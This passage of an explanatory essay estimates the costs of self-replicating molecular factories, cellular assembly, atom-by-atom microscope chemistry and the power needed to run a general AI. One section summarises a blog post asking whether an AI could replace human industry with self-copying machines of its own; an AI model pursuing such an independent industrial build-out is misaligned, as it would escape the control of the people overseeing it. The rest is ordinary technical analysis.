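Phoenix assumed much larger losses of around 4,000 zJ per atom for friction, 1,000 for the chemistry and 1,000 for computation, then rounded the total up to 10,000. The design also avoids mills. A mill is efficient because each station does one thing, but nobody has worked out how many different stations a factory would need to make all its own parts. A programmable fabricator can make anything within its chemistry but uses far more energy. Generality conflicts with energy efficiency here, just as Hall found that it conflicts with speed.

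The assembler with the $100,000 energy bill is an outlier for a different reason. It copies itself slowly and draws power the whole time, so only about 0.001 per cent of its energy does necessary chemical work, by Freitas and Merkle's calculation. If it lost only the bond energy they treat as the minimum, it would need about 60 megajoules per kilogram. They expect later designs to do much better, but the design closest to a first working assembler is the most wasteful by a factor of several thousand.

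Freitas's estimate of a dollar per kilogram leaves out the electricity to run the factory. It consists of 70 cents for feedstock, ten for the machine and 20 for taxes, licences and finance. Omitting electricity is reasonable if the factory powers itself, as Drexler's does. But by Phoenix's energy figure, a household that made 4,400 kilograms of goods a year would need 616,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost more than $60,000.

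Freitas chose the $4,400 purchase price because people already pay that much for a good television or refrigerator. He thought the machine might cost only $10 to make. He assumed that manufacturers and governments would prevent household machines from copying themselves, since nobody could make money selling a product that makes more of itself. If so, buyers would benefit from cheap replication only as far as competition lowered prices.

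Heat limits how fast an owner can run Phoenix's factory. At full speed it gives off 200 kilowatts and needs almost two litres of icy coolant a second. Phoenix thought it suitable for a home if it ran more slowly. On three kilowatts, it would take nearly eight days to make four kilograms and 18 days to copy itself. Making the copy would use about 1,300 kilowatt-hours, or $130 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting cooling. That easily meets the household cost threshold, but the doubling time is now days rather than hours. Freitas also estimates that about 10 kilograms of active nanomachinery per person would produce as much extra heat as the Earth can take without ecological damage.

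### One kilogram against steel, aluminium and chips

Making one kilogram of diamond from propane would take 1.22 kilograms of the gas, which is 82 per cent carbon by mass. At the prices Freitas found in 2005, that much propane costs 38 cents wholesale or $1.10 delivered to a home. The left-over hydrogen becomes two kilograms of water. Acetylene is a more convenient starting molecule and contains less hydrogen to dispose of, but the same amount of carbon would cost about $19, mainly because the gas is unstable and the law requires expensive tanks. Energy would add $14 (140 kilowatt-hours) by Phoenix's figure and nothing by Drexler's.

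Making a kilogram of steel from ore takes roughly 20 megajoules, and smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 50 megajoules of electricity. Computer chips take far more energy. A modern chip factory uses roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilowatt-hours to process one 300-millimetre silicon wafer, which weighs about 130 grams, so finished silicon takes perhaps 30,000 to 55,000 megajoules per kilogram.

Phoenix's 500 megajoules are 25 times the figure for steel, ten times that for aluminium, and about a hundredth of that for chips. Diamondoid would be much stronger than metal, so a product could use less of it. Freitas assumed a tenfold saving, which would reduce a two-tonne car to 200 kilograms. With that saving, Phoenix's factory would use about as much energy as aluminium and more than twice as much as steel. Only a process nearly as efficient as Drexler's would use less energy than steel.

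For chips, even a very inefficient assembler would be good enough. The Merkle-Freitas device, at $100,000 per kilogram, compares well with the $6.9 million that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives for a kilogram of the active surfaces of computer chips. The chip made up nearly all the cost of the earlier $53 replicator, and a replicator could get its frame and casing from ordinary metalworking and use an assembler only for its processors. The assembler's energy use would then hardly affect the total. But the comparison assumes that the assembler can make a working computer, and nobody has yet built the tiny mechanical computers in Phoenix's design either, which use sliding rods in place of transistors.

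### Objections that would raise the cost

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. Rintamaki recounts his dispute with Drexler, which began with Smalley's 2001 article in *Scientific American* and ended with an exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley argued that an assembler would have to manage about ten atoms at once to control a reaction, and that there isn't room for that many manipulators, or "fingers" (the "fat fingers" problem). He also argued that the atom being moved would bond to the manipulator and not come off (the "sticky fingers" problem). Drexler replied that a tool tip with about three atoms can do the job without ten separate fingers, and that experimenters had already picked up and put down single atoms.

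Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate, and the experiments do seem to show that such reactions are possible, but they don't establish the cost. A machine with sticky fingers could still work if it detected each failure. A tip that releases its atom nine times out of ten would need only about 11 per cent more attempts. But detecting failures takes sensors, which Phoenix left out to keep the factory simple. Fat fingers might rule out only some reactions, in which case the machine could make fewer materials and would need more vitamins. The Merkle-Freitas assembler already has a separate port for vitamins, because its tools contain atoms such as silicon or tin that its hydrocarbon feedstock doesn't provide.

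The physicist Richard Jones, in the book *Soft Machines*, objected that the molecular world is a bad place for rigid machinery. Heat keeps every part shaking, and surfaces that come close together tend to stick. Drexler's answer to the shaking is stiffness. A part held by a spring of stiffness k at temperature T wanders by a typical distance

σ = √(k_B·T/k)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre limits the wandering to about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a carbon-carbon bond. This is why Drexler made the arms thick and stubby. The remedy gets expensive if the tolerances are tighter than expected, because halving σ requires four times the stiffness.

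Phoenix's machinery uses this stickiness to grip blocks, and less than a square millimetre of contact would hold the heaviest one. Rintamaki considers that *Nanosystems* had already rigorously addressed Jones's points about position, chemistry and errors. But Jones did identify the weakest number in the designs' cost estimates, which is friction. It is the largest item in Phoenix's energy budget, and Phoenix says that nobody can estimate it reliably without a detailed design for the fabricator. If it were ten times larger, the total would be 42,000 zJ per atom, or about $58 of electricity per kilogram. At that price, an assembler could still compete with a chip factory, but hardly anyone would use it to make bulk materials.

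Philip Moriarty, a physicist who works with scanning probe microscopes, pressed Phoenix on the chemistry in a long published exchange. To build diamond, a machine needs a complete cycle of reactions that loads a tool, places the atoms, deals with edges and corners, and restores the tool for the next use. Nobody had shown such a cycle working. Phoenix's paper assumes that whoever builds the first fabricator will have found a few reliable reactions, and doesn't try to demonstrate the cycle. The fullest reply was a 2008 theoretical study that set out a minimal set of tools for building diamond. According to Rintamaki, no published experiment has directly followed it up. Moriarty got British research funding to test the chemistry in the laboratory.

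This objection affects all the cost figures, because energy per kilogram is energy per reaction multiplied by the number of reactions. A cycle that needed five steps where the designs assume one would multiply the energy used for chemistry, though not necessarily the energy used for friction or computation. Phoenix allowed only 1,000 zJ for chemistry, so a fivefold increase would bring the itemised total to the 10,000 zJ that the estimate already uses. An unreliable step would be a much bigger problem than one that uses a lot of energy.

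The machines also need a clean interior, since a tool reactive enough to build diamond will react with any stray molecule. Maintaining a vacuum needn't be expensive for a factory that builds its own walls. In Phoenix's design, the outer shell, interior walls and bracing together make up about 1.4 of the 9.4 kilograms. The cost of pure feedstock is harder to estimate. Phoenix notes that ultrapure complex chemicals can cost thousands of dollars per gram, or millions per kilogram. The proposed solution is for the machine to do the last stage of purification itself, with binding sites that fit only the right molecule. If the sites work, the machine can use ordinary industrial gas; otherwise, the feedstock could cost more than everything else combined.

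Errors would affect the cost mainly by shortening the machine's life. Drexler's simplest assembler, with about 20 million atoms, could tolerate one mistake in 100 million operations, and he expected mature systems to make one in 10¹⁵. Each of Phoenix's cubes contains up to 1.4 billion atoms. With one operation per atom, a cube of that size would contain 14 mistakes on average at the first rate, and only about one cube in 700,000 would contain any at the second. At one mistake in a trillion operations, about one cube in 700 would have a flaw. Phoenix's factory permanently shuts down any fabricator that jams or makes a block that won't fit, so if every flaw had that effect, the factory would lose around 1 per cent of its fabricators a day at that rate. Many flaws would be harmless, and a better design could throw away the bad block and keep the fabricator. But Freitas's ten cents for capital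 depends on a lifetime of ten years, which requires either an extremely low error rate or repair machinery that Phoenix didn't include.

Phoenix did allow for radiation damage. At a damage rate of 3 per cent a year for each cubic micrometre of machinery, some 10 billion fabricators would fail in every three-hour cycle. The design therefore includes nine units where eight would do in each of the first four stages of assembly, which adds about 60 per cent to the mass of the fabricators. Replacing damaged blocks adds one cycle to the time needed to make a copy. These additions are modest, which suggests that protecting against rare, scattered failures would not make a nanofactory expensive.

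### The National Research Council's verdict

The US Congress asked the National Research Council whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices, and the Council's committee chose to examine programmable molecular manufacturing as well. In its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), the committee accepted that the technical arguments for Drexler's proposals use established science, and it did not call the proposals impossible. But it found the arguments hard to evaluate because experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and thermodynamic efficiency that such systems could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

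Those quantities determine the cost. A supporter can fairly reply that a range is still informative when the exact value is unknown, and the comparison with chips shows that some conclusions hold across a very wide range. The committee said that a practical system for making large objects would need very high speed, a very low error rate and near-perfect thermodynamic efficiency. The efficiency requirement was probably too strict. Phoenix's factory is far from perfectly efficient and would still make a kilogram of intricate machinery for less than $20 of energy. The requirement is closer to the truth for the committee's own example of cheap buildings, since $20 per kilogram would be far too expensive for a wall.

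The committee recommended funding experiments that connect to the theoretical models. Only such experiments can replace the assumed numbers with measured ones. Progress has been slow. In September 2023, 31 years after *Nanosystems*, a workshop in San Francisco was still collecting proposals for the basic architecture, according to the Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023). One proposal was a "molecular printer" that would position molecular blocks already made by ordinary chemistry.

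## What do living cells and laboratory tools show about the cost of building with molecules?

Cells build with molecules all the time, and biologists can measure what they use. These measurements roughly agree with the most optimistic design for a molecular factory. Laboratories have also begun to assemble tiny structures atom by atom under mechanical control, but their instruments are too slow to make a gram of anything.

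### Natural replicators

Armstrong and Sandberg arrived at their 30-gram replicator by looking at four organisms:

| Replicator | Mass | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio comma*, a bacterium | 10⁻¹⁶ kg | Copy itself in a general environment |
| *E. coli*, a bacterium | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ kg | Copy itself robustly |
| Smallest seed | 10⁻⁹ kg | Build a structure large enough to see |
| Smallest acorn | 1 gram | Build a large structure |

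They allowed 30 times the mass of the acorn because the replicator would have a harder job. On an asteroid, it would have to position its first solar collectors and extract material from rock. They suggest a body like a centipede's for moving and something like roots for extraction, with help from lasers and mass spectrometers. Each of these exists, but no organism combines them, so the 30 grams is a guess.

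An acorn is also slow to reproduce. It weighs a gram when it falls, but the oak that grows from it usually takes 20 years or more to bear acorns, and by then it weighs tonnes. This matters little for a spacecraft, which only has to carry the acorn, but it matters a great deal to an investor waiting for the second generation.

### What a bacterium spends

Cells power nearly all their work with ATP, a small molecule that releases energy when it reacts with water. In *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), a textbook chapter, the biologist Michael Lynch estimates that building a cell the size of *E. coli* takes about 30 billion ATP molecules. In 2015, Lynch and Georgi Marinov used the same kind of accounting to calculate how much energy a cell uses on a single gene.

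The total includes both the direct cost, which is the ATP the cell uses up, and the opportunity cost, which is the ATP it could have made by burning the food it turned into its own body. An average amino acid, the building block of proteins, has a direct cost of about 6 ATP and an opportunity cost of about 24.

Martin (2026), in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, objects that a cell that burned all that food would have nothing left to grow with. Laboratory cultures of *E. coli* produce about 16 grams of dry cells for each mole of ATP they make, or 10.5 billion ATP per cell. Martin calculates that Lynch's method would require 44 billion per cell once maintenance is included. To make that much, the bacterium would have to get about 120 ATP from each molecule of glucose, but even an efficient one gets roughly 30.

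There is also a theoretical minimum. Ortega-Arzola, Higgins and Cockell (2024), in *The minimum energy required to build a cell*, calculated the energy needed to join a cell's building blocks together if they are all there to begin with. Using their value for the energy in ATP and Martin's figure for the dry mass of a cell, the estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate for *E. coli* | ATP per cell | Energy per kg of dry cells |
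|---|---|---|
| Minimum for joining ready-made blocks (Ortega-Arzola and colleagues) | 1.6 billion | 0.33 MJ |
| Making and joining the blocks, from a 1970s calculation (Martin) | 5.8 billion | 1.2 MJ |
| ATP that growing cells make (Martin) | 10.5 billion | 2.2 MJ |
| Total with opportunity costs (*The Costs of Cellular Features*) | 30 billion | 6.2 MJ |

Much of this dispute is over how to classify a cell's food, which matters little to someone who wants to know what a replicator costs. The food that becomes part of the cell is feedstock, and the food the cell burns is energy. At 30 ATP per glucose, a bacterium burns sugar containing about 6 megajoules to make a kilogram of dry cells, less than a third of the energy needed to make a kilogram of steel from ore. That much electricity would cost 17 cents. The sugar that supplies the carbon adds perhaps another dollar, and dried yeast sells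 for a few dollars a kilogram.

A cell's complexity seems to make little difference to the minimum energy per gram. Ortega-Arzola and colleagues also did the calculation for yeast, an average mammalian cell and JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers had stripped down to little more than the genes it needs to live. All four minimums were between 311 and 354 joules per gram, so the stripped-down cell needs less energy in total only because it is small.

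### England's lower bound

The physicist Jeremy England asked how much less heat a bacterium could release and still copy itself. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, starts from the fact that the laws governing individual particles work equally well backwards. A process is irreversible only because its reverse is unlikely, and the more unlikely the reverse is, the more entropy the process must create. For any change from one kind of state to another,

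Q/(k_B·T) + ΔS ≥ ln(P_forward/P_reverse)

where Q is the average heat released, ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy (in units of k_B), and the two P's are the probabilities of the change and of its reverse.

England calculated the minimum heat a dividing bacterium must release by putting an upper limit on the probability of the reverse process, in which the bacterium falls apart into its own food. Nobody can observe this reversal, so the limit comes from how slowly proteins break down. An *E. coli* cell contains about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, which link the amino acids in its proteins, and a single bond survives for around 600 years in water. It is extremely unlikely that all of them would break within one 20-minute division, which implies that the cell must release at least 42 k_B·T of heat per peptide bond. The measured heat is 220 k_B·T per bond, between five and six times the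 minimum. The true minimum might be higher, since England ignored how unlikely it is for carbon dioxide to turn back into oxygen.

The measured heat comes to about 5 megajoules per kilogram of dry cells, close to the 6 megajoules calculated from burning sugar. That is about 60 zJ for each of the cell's roughly 25 billion atoms. Drexler's desktop factory needs the same 60 zJ per atom to drive its machinery, which looked very optimistic compared with Phoenix's 10,000 zJ. But the bacterium already assembles molecules with losses this low. The Merkle-Freitas assembler would use over 700,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the bacterium.

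A diamond machine would last much longer than a bacterium. In England's analysis, building a more durable product releases more heat at minimum, because the product is less likely to fall apart again. The increase is small, though, because it depends on the logarithm of how long the product lasts. If the bonds lasted a million times longer, the minimum heat would not quite double.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, doubts that any such general lower bound exists. England had also applied the inequality to a simple population in which each replicator copies itself at a rate g and turns back into its ingredients at a rate δ. The entropy created per copy then has to be at least ln(g/δ). Kolchinsky shows that for a population of n replicators this becomes ln(g/δ) + ln n, which rises without limit as the population grows. No real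 replicator creates unlimited entropy per copy, so none can behave as this model describes. Replicators usually decay into waste rather than their original ingredients, and in that case no universal law connects the heat of copying with the rate of decay.

Kolchinsky accepts the more general inequality but points out that estimates of this kind can be many orders of magnitude below the actual heat released. England's factor of five or six is therefore a poor guide to how much energy a better replicator could save. The cost assumption doesn't depend on that factor, because the 5 megajoules per kilogram is a measurement and would still hold if the theory were wrong.

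### From a cheap replicator to a cheap universal one

So cheap molecular replication is physically possible. But Tipler's argument and Armstrong and Sandberg's both depend on a replicator that can also make solar panels, computers and rockets. Cells build almost entirely from amino acids, nucleotides, lipids and carbohydrates. A few add minerals, such as the silica in diatoms or the mineral in animal bone, but no cell makes copper wire or transistors.

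Living cells also depend on their surroundings. The bacterium in England's example lives in warm broth full of ready-made protein fragments. Plants live on air, water, sunlight and a few minerals, so a replicator needn't be fed by other organisms. But plants still need liquid water, and the highest temperature at which anyone has found life is 395 kelvin (122°C). Even in good conditions, growth soon stops. Martin notes that, with enough food, one *E. coli* dividing three times an hour would have descendants outweighing the Earth in under 48 hours.

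Cells can be programmed to make different proteins. Their ribosomes, which build the proteins, link amino acids in whatever order their instructions specify. The products vary enormously in shape and function, but they are always protein.

*The Costs of Cellular Features* provides a way to estimate how much energy a cell would need to make a wider range of molecules. A new feature that adds a given fraction to the energy budget lengthens the cell's division time by about the same fraction. An *E. coli*-sized cell holds about 1,700 copies of the average gene's protein. At 320 amino acids per protein and 30 ATP per amino acid, one extra gene uses about 0.05 per cent of the budget. A thousand new enzymes would make each division take roughly 50 per cent longer, which is tolerable for a much more versatile machine. Lynch calculates that mutation will tend to destroy a feature unless its benefit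 makes up for the energy it uses, so evolution has had little reason to add so many. The narrow range of molecules that cells make may therefore reflect what they had a use for more than what their energy budgets allow.

This estimate covers only products that enzymes can make. Diamond-building tools need a vacuum, where parts can't drift into place as they do in most of a cell's assembly. Cells also tolerate more errors. A ribosome inserts about one wrong amino acid in every few thousand, and the cell breaks down many of the faulty proteins and makes new ones. Drexler's simplest assembler could tolerate only one mistake in 100 million operations. Because a universal assembler of his kind would work and fail differently from a cell, the cell's energy use can't simply be applied to it. The estimate does still remove one reason for thinking such a machine must be wasteful.

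### Placing atoms with a microscope

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, is doing the closest thing to Drexler's kind of chemistry. Its researchers use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which ordinarily holds a sharp metal tip just above a surface and maps the atoms by measuring a tiny current. Experimenters have used such tips to move atoms since 1989, when IBM researchers spelt "IBM" in xenon atoms. But the arrangement of atoms at the end of a metal tip is hard to control, so chemical reactions performed with the tip are hard to repeat.

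Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, reversed the roles of tip and surface in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). Identical molecules on a flat silicon surface act as the tip. The probe above them ends in a small, flat silicon plateau, where the building takes place. The first experiments removed hydrogen atoms from the plateau.

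In 2026 the company began adding carbon. Each molecular tool has three legs and a rigid cage of atoms, topped by a germanium atom that carries two carbon atoms and an iodine cap. The operator removes the cap with a voltage, switches the voltage off, and lowers the plateau in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonds to it. When the operator pulls the plateau back, the bond to the germanium breaks and the carbon pair stays on the plateau. Working at 4 kelvin, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues placed a single pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, arranged nine pairs in an X, and built chains of four carbon atoms by adding one pair to another (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026).

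Their most complicated structure needed four successful transfers in a row, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent, so a first attempt from scratch would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. That is very good for hand-built chemistry, but the error rate for a single pair is still nearly seven million times what Drexler's simplest assembler could tolerate.

Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem is real, but better tools can partly solve it. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the same tool on bare silicon, without the protective layer of hydrogen that Cowie's team had used. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often kept the carbon and pulled out a silicon atom as well. To make a tool that would always remove silicon, the researchers replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which holds on more tightly,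 and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and in all 100 at 77 kelvin, a temperature that needs only liquid nitrogen. A hundred successes can't rule out a failure rate of 3 per cent, but they suggest that better tools could make some steps much more reliable.

The National Research Council asked for experiments like these in 2006. The experiments don't yet include the complete cycle Moriarty wanted to see, in which a machine reloads its tool and uses it again. Cowie and colleagues use a fresh molecule as the tool for each transfer. The tool weighs about 20 times as much as the carbon it delivers, so delivering a gram of carbon would use up about 20 grams of a specially made chemical. At the thousands of dollars per gram that Phoenix mentions for such chemicals, the tools alone would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

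### How long would a gram take?

A gram of carbon contains 5 × 10²² atoms. Suppose an operator could place one pair of them every minute, a generous rate given that Cowie's team takes a new image after every step of the approach. The table compares this operator with faster builders, including a bacterium making a gram of dry cells in ideal broth.

| Builder | Atoms placed per second | Time to make one gram |
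|---|---|---|
| One probe, a carbon pair per minute | 0.03 | 48 million billion years |
| One probe, an atom per second | 1 | 1.6 million billion years |
| One robot arm at Drexler's target speed | 1 million | 1.6 billion years |
| One *E. coli*, if its offspring did nothing | 21 million | 130 million years |
| One *E. coli* and all its descendants | Doubles every 20 minutes | 14 hours |

A present-day probe microscope would need more than three million times the age of the universe to build one gram. Finishing in a year would take about six million microscopes for every person alive. If each microscope cost a dollar an hour to run, the gram would cost nearly four million times the world's annual economic output.

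Nobody at the company proposes to make bulk materials this way, and a few dozen well-placed atoms might be valuable in an electronic device. Faster microscopes would help, but the table shows that speed alone does little. A bacterium is hundreds of millions of times faster than the probe and would still need 130 million years working alone. Nearly all of its advantage comes from making new bacteria that help with the work. The molecular tools in Ottawa can't make another molecular tool, let alone another microscope.

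### DNA origami and designed proteins

Chemists already make complicated molecular objects in gram quantities by letting the molecules assemble themselves. In DNA origami, they mix a long strand of DNA with about 200 short strands, each designed to stick to specific places on the long one. As the mixture cools, the short strands pull the long one into the planned shape. All the copies form at the same time, and a gram contains around 10¹⁷ of them.

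DNA origami used to cost something like $100,000 a gram because its short strands were synthetic. In 2017 Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich showed that viruses grown in bacteria could produce all the strands, and estimated that large-scale production would bring the price down to roughly $200 a gram. At $200,000 a kilogram, that is still about 10,000 times Phoenix's energy bill for a nanofactory. It is only about 3 per cent of the price per kilogram of the active surfaces of computer chips, so origami could be affordable as a frame for tiny devices. However, the frame is made of DNA, and its designer can position things only to within a few nanometres, many times the length of a chemical bond.

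Designed proteins can be even cheaper. Software finds a sequence of amino acids that should fold into the required shape, a supplier makes the gene for perhaps $100, and bacteria make the protein. After that, the cost depends mostly on purity. Crude industrial enzymes cost about $10 a kilogram to produce, while highly purified antibody drugs cost about $100 a gram. This also suggests that the cost of pure materials could matter more to an assembler than the cost of energy.

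Both methods offer cheap, programmable construction, but only of DNA or protein, and both rely on living cells to do the copying. Drexler suggested in 1981 that designed proteins could be used to build the first machines for working with harder materials. If that worked, it would lower the cost of the seed, but it would not show how efficiently the later machines would run.

### If Drexler is wrong

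Perhaps none of this matters, because something else would do the job. That is the argument of *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a post from September 2025 whose author wanted to know whether an AI could replace human industry with machines of its own. The author, who admits to knowing little physics, makes three claims, each meant to hold if the one before it fails:

- Molecular machines could take so many forms that an argument against one design is unlikely to rule out all the others. Evolution has tried only a small part of what is possible.
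- If biology really is the best that chemistry allows at that scale, engineers could still combine it with ordinary machinery. Humans are made of cells and build power stations, so a designed species could carry plans for a reactor or a chip factory in its DNA and build them by instinct.
- If living things are too hard to redesign, robotic factories could copy themselves at full size. The author cites an estimate that such a factory would double in about five weeks.

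One person who replied had followed Freitas and Merkle's work on diamond since the 1990s and thought it had "petered out". The Ottawa papers, which began to appear three months later, suggest that this judgment was premature, although they describe work on silicon. This person thought synthetic biology was more promising because it works with the physics of small wet things, but saw no obvious way for it to make computer chips. If so, the designed species would need chips supplied from outside as "vitamins", just as a factory would.

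Another commenter offered animals as a proof of concept. Some can double their total mass in one to three days on simple feed, so a central computer might direct large numbers of them by radio as an industrial workforce. Someone else objected that although fruit flies multiply quickly, millions of them don't join together into a large machine, and a single fly can't learn the kind of work required.

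The most useful reply for estimating costs was about machine shops. A good machine shop can make most of the parts of another one, which supports the post's third claim. But the commenter guessed that this would take one shop around five years, and that it would still have to buy the electronics, the hardest cutting tools and possibly the bearings. Five years is about 50 times as long as five weeks, so twenty doublings would take a century instead of less than two years.

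Whether Drexler "may as well be right" therefore depends on what someone wants the replicator for. A civilisation with millions of years to settle the galaxy could use any of the three replicators. People who hope to get rich in their lifetimes could accept a doubling time of five weeks but not one of five years. Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram payload is too small for any machine shop. It would have to carry either Drexler's machines or the designed species, and the species would have to start from something about the size of a handful of acorns.

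## How much would it cost to run a general AI?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which would cost less than $18 a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. With that brain, a person can learn to run a mine, find the fault in a pump and design a better pump. Armstrong and Sandberg's first assumption, that humans will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, applies better to general AI than to their 30-gram replicator, because a brain already has the generality that a replicator's AI would need, while an acorn can only make oaks.

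Engineers don't know how to build a brain, though, and a computer that did the same work might need far more power. How much more depends on how much computation it takes to match a brain.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. The main method is to count the signals that pass through synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it must perform 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10 per cent.

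The table converts these figures into power at 10¹² operations per joule, a round number for recent hardware.

| Operations per second | Carlsmith's judgment | Power | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of the plausible range | 10 W | $9 |
| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough | 1 kW | $880 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of the plausible range | 100 kW | $88,000 |
| 10²¹ | Under 10 per cent chance of needing more | 1 GW | $880 million |

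On the middle estimate, the AI would use 50 times as much power as a brain but less than an electric kettle, so a household could run it. On the estimate in the last row, only a state could. The uncertainty about the brain is therefore large enough to move the cost from the household threshold to the state threshold.

The requirement could be lower than any of these figures, because the most efficient way to do a task may not be the brain's way. It could also be higher in practice, because Carlsmith counts only arithmetic and assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough. One researcher who simulated a brain couldn't store 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so the program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every step.

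### What a 2026 chip does with a kilowatt

Nvidia's B200, a chip that many AI data centres use in 2026, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws a kilowatt. At that efficiency, the middle estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second takes about 440 watts, as much as 22 brains use. Many AI models also work well with less precise 4-bit numbers after training, and the B200 handles those four times as fast, so the power needed falls to 110 watts. In January 2026 Nvidia announced a successor, Rubin, with a top speed of 50 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations a second. If Rubin draws around two kilowatts, 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 40 watts, twice what a brain uses.

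These are peak speeds, and a working chip spends much of its time waiting for data. The rest of the server and its cooling also need power, perhaps 800 watts for each kilowatt that goes to the chip. A B200 doing 16-bit work at 30 per cent of its peak would need about 2.7 kilowatts to sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second. A kilowatt is still a fair round figure, but today's hardware could need several times more or less, depending on what numerical precision a replicator's AI would require, which nobody knows.

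Electricity is also the smaller part of the cost. If a B200 costs $35,000 and lasts four years, it costs a dollar an hour to own, compared with about 18 cents an hour for power. Making chips as cheaply as Drexler hoped to make diamond would cut the cost of running an AI far more than free electricity would. The first premise of the cost assumption therefore depends partly on the second and third, because a machine that can't make its own AI's processors has to get them from outside.

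### The limit set by physics

Computers could become much more efficient before they met a physical barrier. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k_B·T·ln 2

of heat. At room temperature this is 2.9 zeptojoules, in the unit that measured the assemblers' losses. A chip that performs 10¹² operations per joule spends a billion zeptojoules on each.

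An arithmetic operation in an ordinary circuit erases many bits. If we guess that it erases 1,000, the minimum energy per operation is 2,900 zeptojoules, and today's hardware uses about 350,000 times as much. At the limit, a computer could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second on three milliwatts. Even the 10²¹ in the table's last row would take only three kilowatts. If the efficiency of chips kept doubling every two or three years, closing the gap would take roughly 37 to 55 years, but engineers might not get close to the limit.

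Carlsmith uses the same formula to set an upper bound on how much computation the brain does. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. If every operation that matters for thinking erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than that many operations a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, though several of the experts were confident in it.

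Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use less energy, though it would have to run slowly. Drexler's proposed mechanical computers are less ambitious. *Nanosystems* estimates that they would execute 10¹⁶ instructions per joule, about 10,000 times the round figure for current hardware. At that efficiency, 10¹⁵ instructions a second would take a tenth of a watt. An assembler that could build these computers would make general AI very cheap to power, but both the assembler and the computers are hypothetical.

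### Storing an AI and running it

Armstrong and Sandberg allowed a few grams for the AI's data and blueprints, which is generous. They think the strengths of a brain's connections might fill 100 terabytes, which would weigh less than a microgram if stored as densely as in DNA. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) would take up one terabyte at 8 bits each and weigh about nine nanograms at that density. Ordinary electronics could also store this model within a few grams, since a one-terabyte memory card for a phone weighs about a quarter of a gram.

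Running the model takes much faster memory than storing it. To produce each word or piece of a word, a computer may have to read every parameter and do two operations with it. A memory card that delivers 200 million bytes a second would take 83 minutes to read the terabyte once. A B200 can read 8 trillion bytes a second, but its fast memory holds only about 180 billion bytes, so it takes six B200s to hold the model. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at each step, which reduces the reading and arithmetic, but all of them still have to be in memory.

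Reading also takes energy. Moving one bit from a chip's fast memory takes roughly four trillionths of a joule, so reading the whole model takes about 32 joules, while the arithmetic takes 2. A data centre avoids most of this energy use by reading each parameter once and applying it to many users' requests together. A lone probe serves only itself, so unless it can work on many problems in parallel, it will use considerably more energy per thought than a data centre running the same model. Estimates of its running cost based on data-centre prices will then be too low.

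Armstrong and Sandberg set aside mass for the AI but do not budget for its power, which is the harder problem for a 30-gram machine. A compact 30-gram body about three centimetres across, at room temperature in a vacuum, can radiate only about 1.4 watts. A one-kilowatt computer in the asteroid belt would need about 18 square metres of solar panel at 30 per cent efficiency. Even if all 30 grams went into the panel, leaving no mass for the computer, it would be only about a micrometre thick.

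*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) gives a much higher estimate, that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons in the 2050s. That looks too heavy if 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough. An eight-chip B200 server weighs about 140 kilograms and has a peak speed 18 times that, though a spacecraft would also have to carry a power supply, radiators and protection from radiation. Judging by current hardware, the weight would probably be between the two estimates, on the order of 100 kilograms. That is negligible in Freitas's 500-ton replicator but thousands of times too heavy for the 30-gram one.

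### Thinking slowly

A small replicator could run its AI slowly. At 10¹² operations per joule, one watt supports a thousandth of the middle estimate of a brain's computing speed, so thinking that takes a human eight hours would take the AI 11 months. The machine could use this slow AI to build its first solar collectors, then add processors as its power supply grew, much as Hall's single arm copies itself before it builds the complicated factory.

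A slow AI is usually fast enough for a probe. If each copy takes one year of human-level thought that must be done in sequence, an AI running at a thousandth of human speed would need a thousand years per copy. That delay slowed Barlow's expansion only slightly, but investors at home could not wait that long for the second factory.

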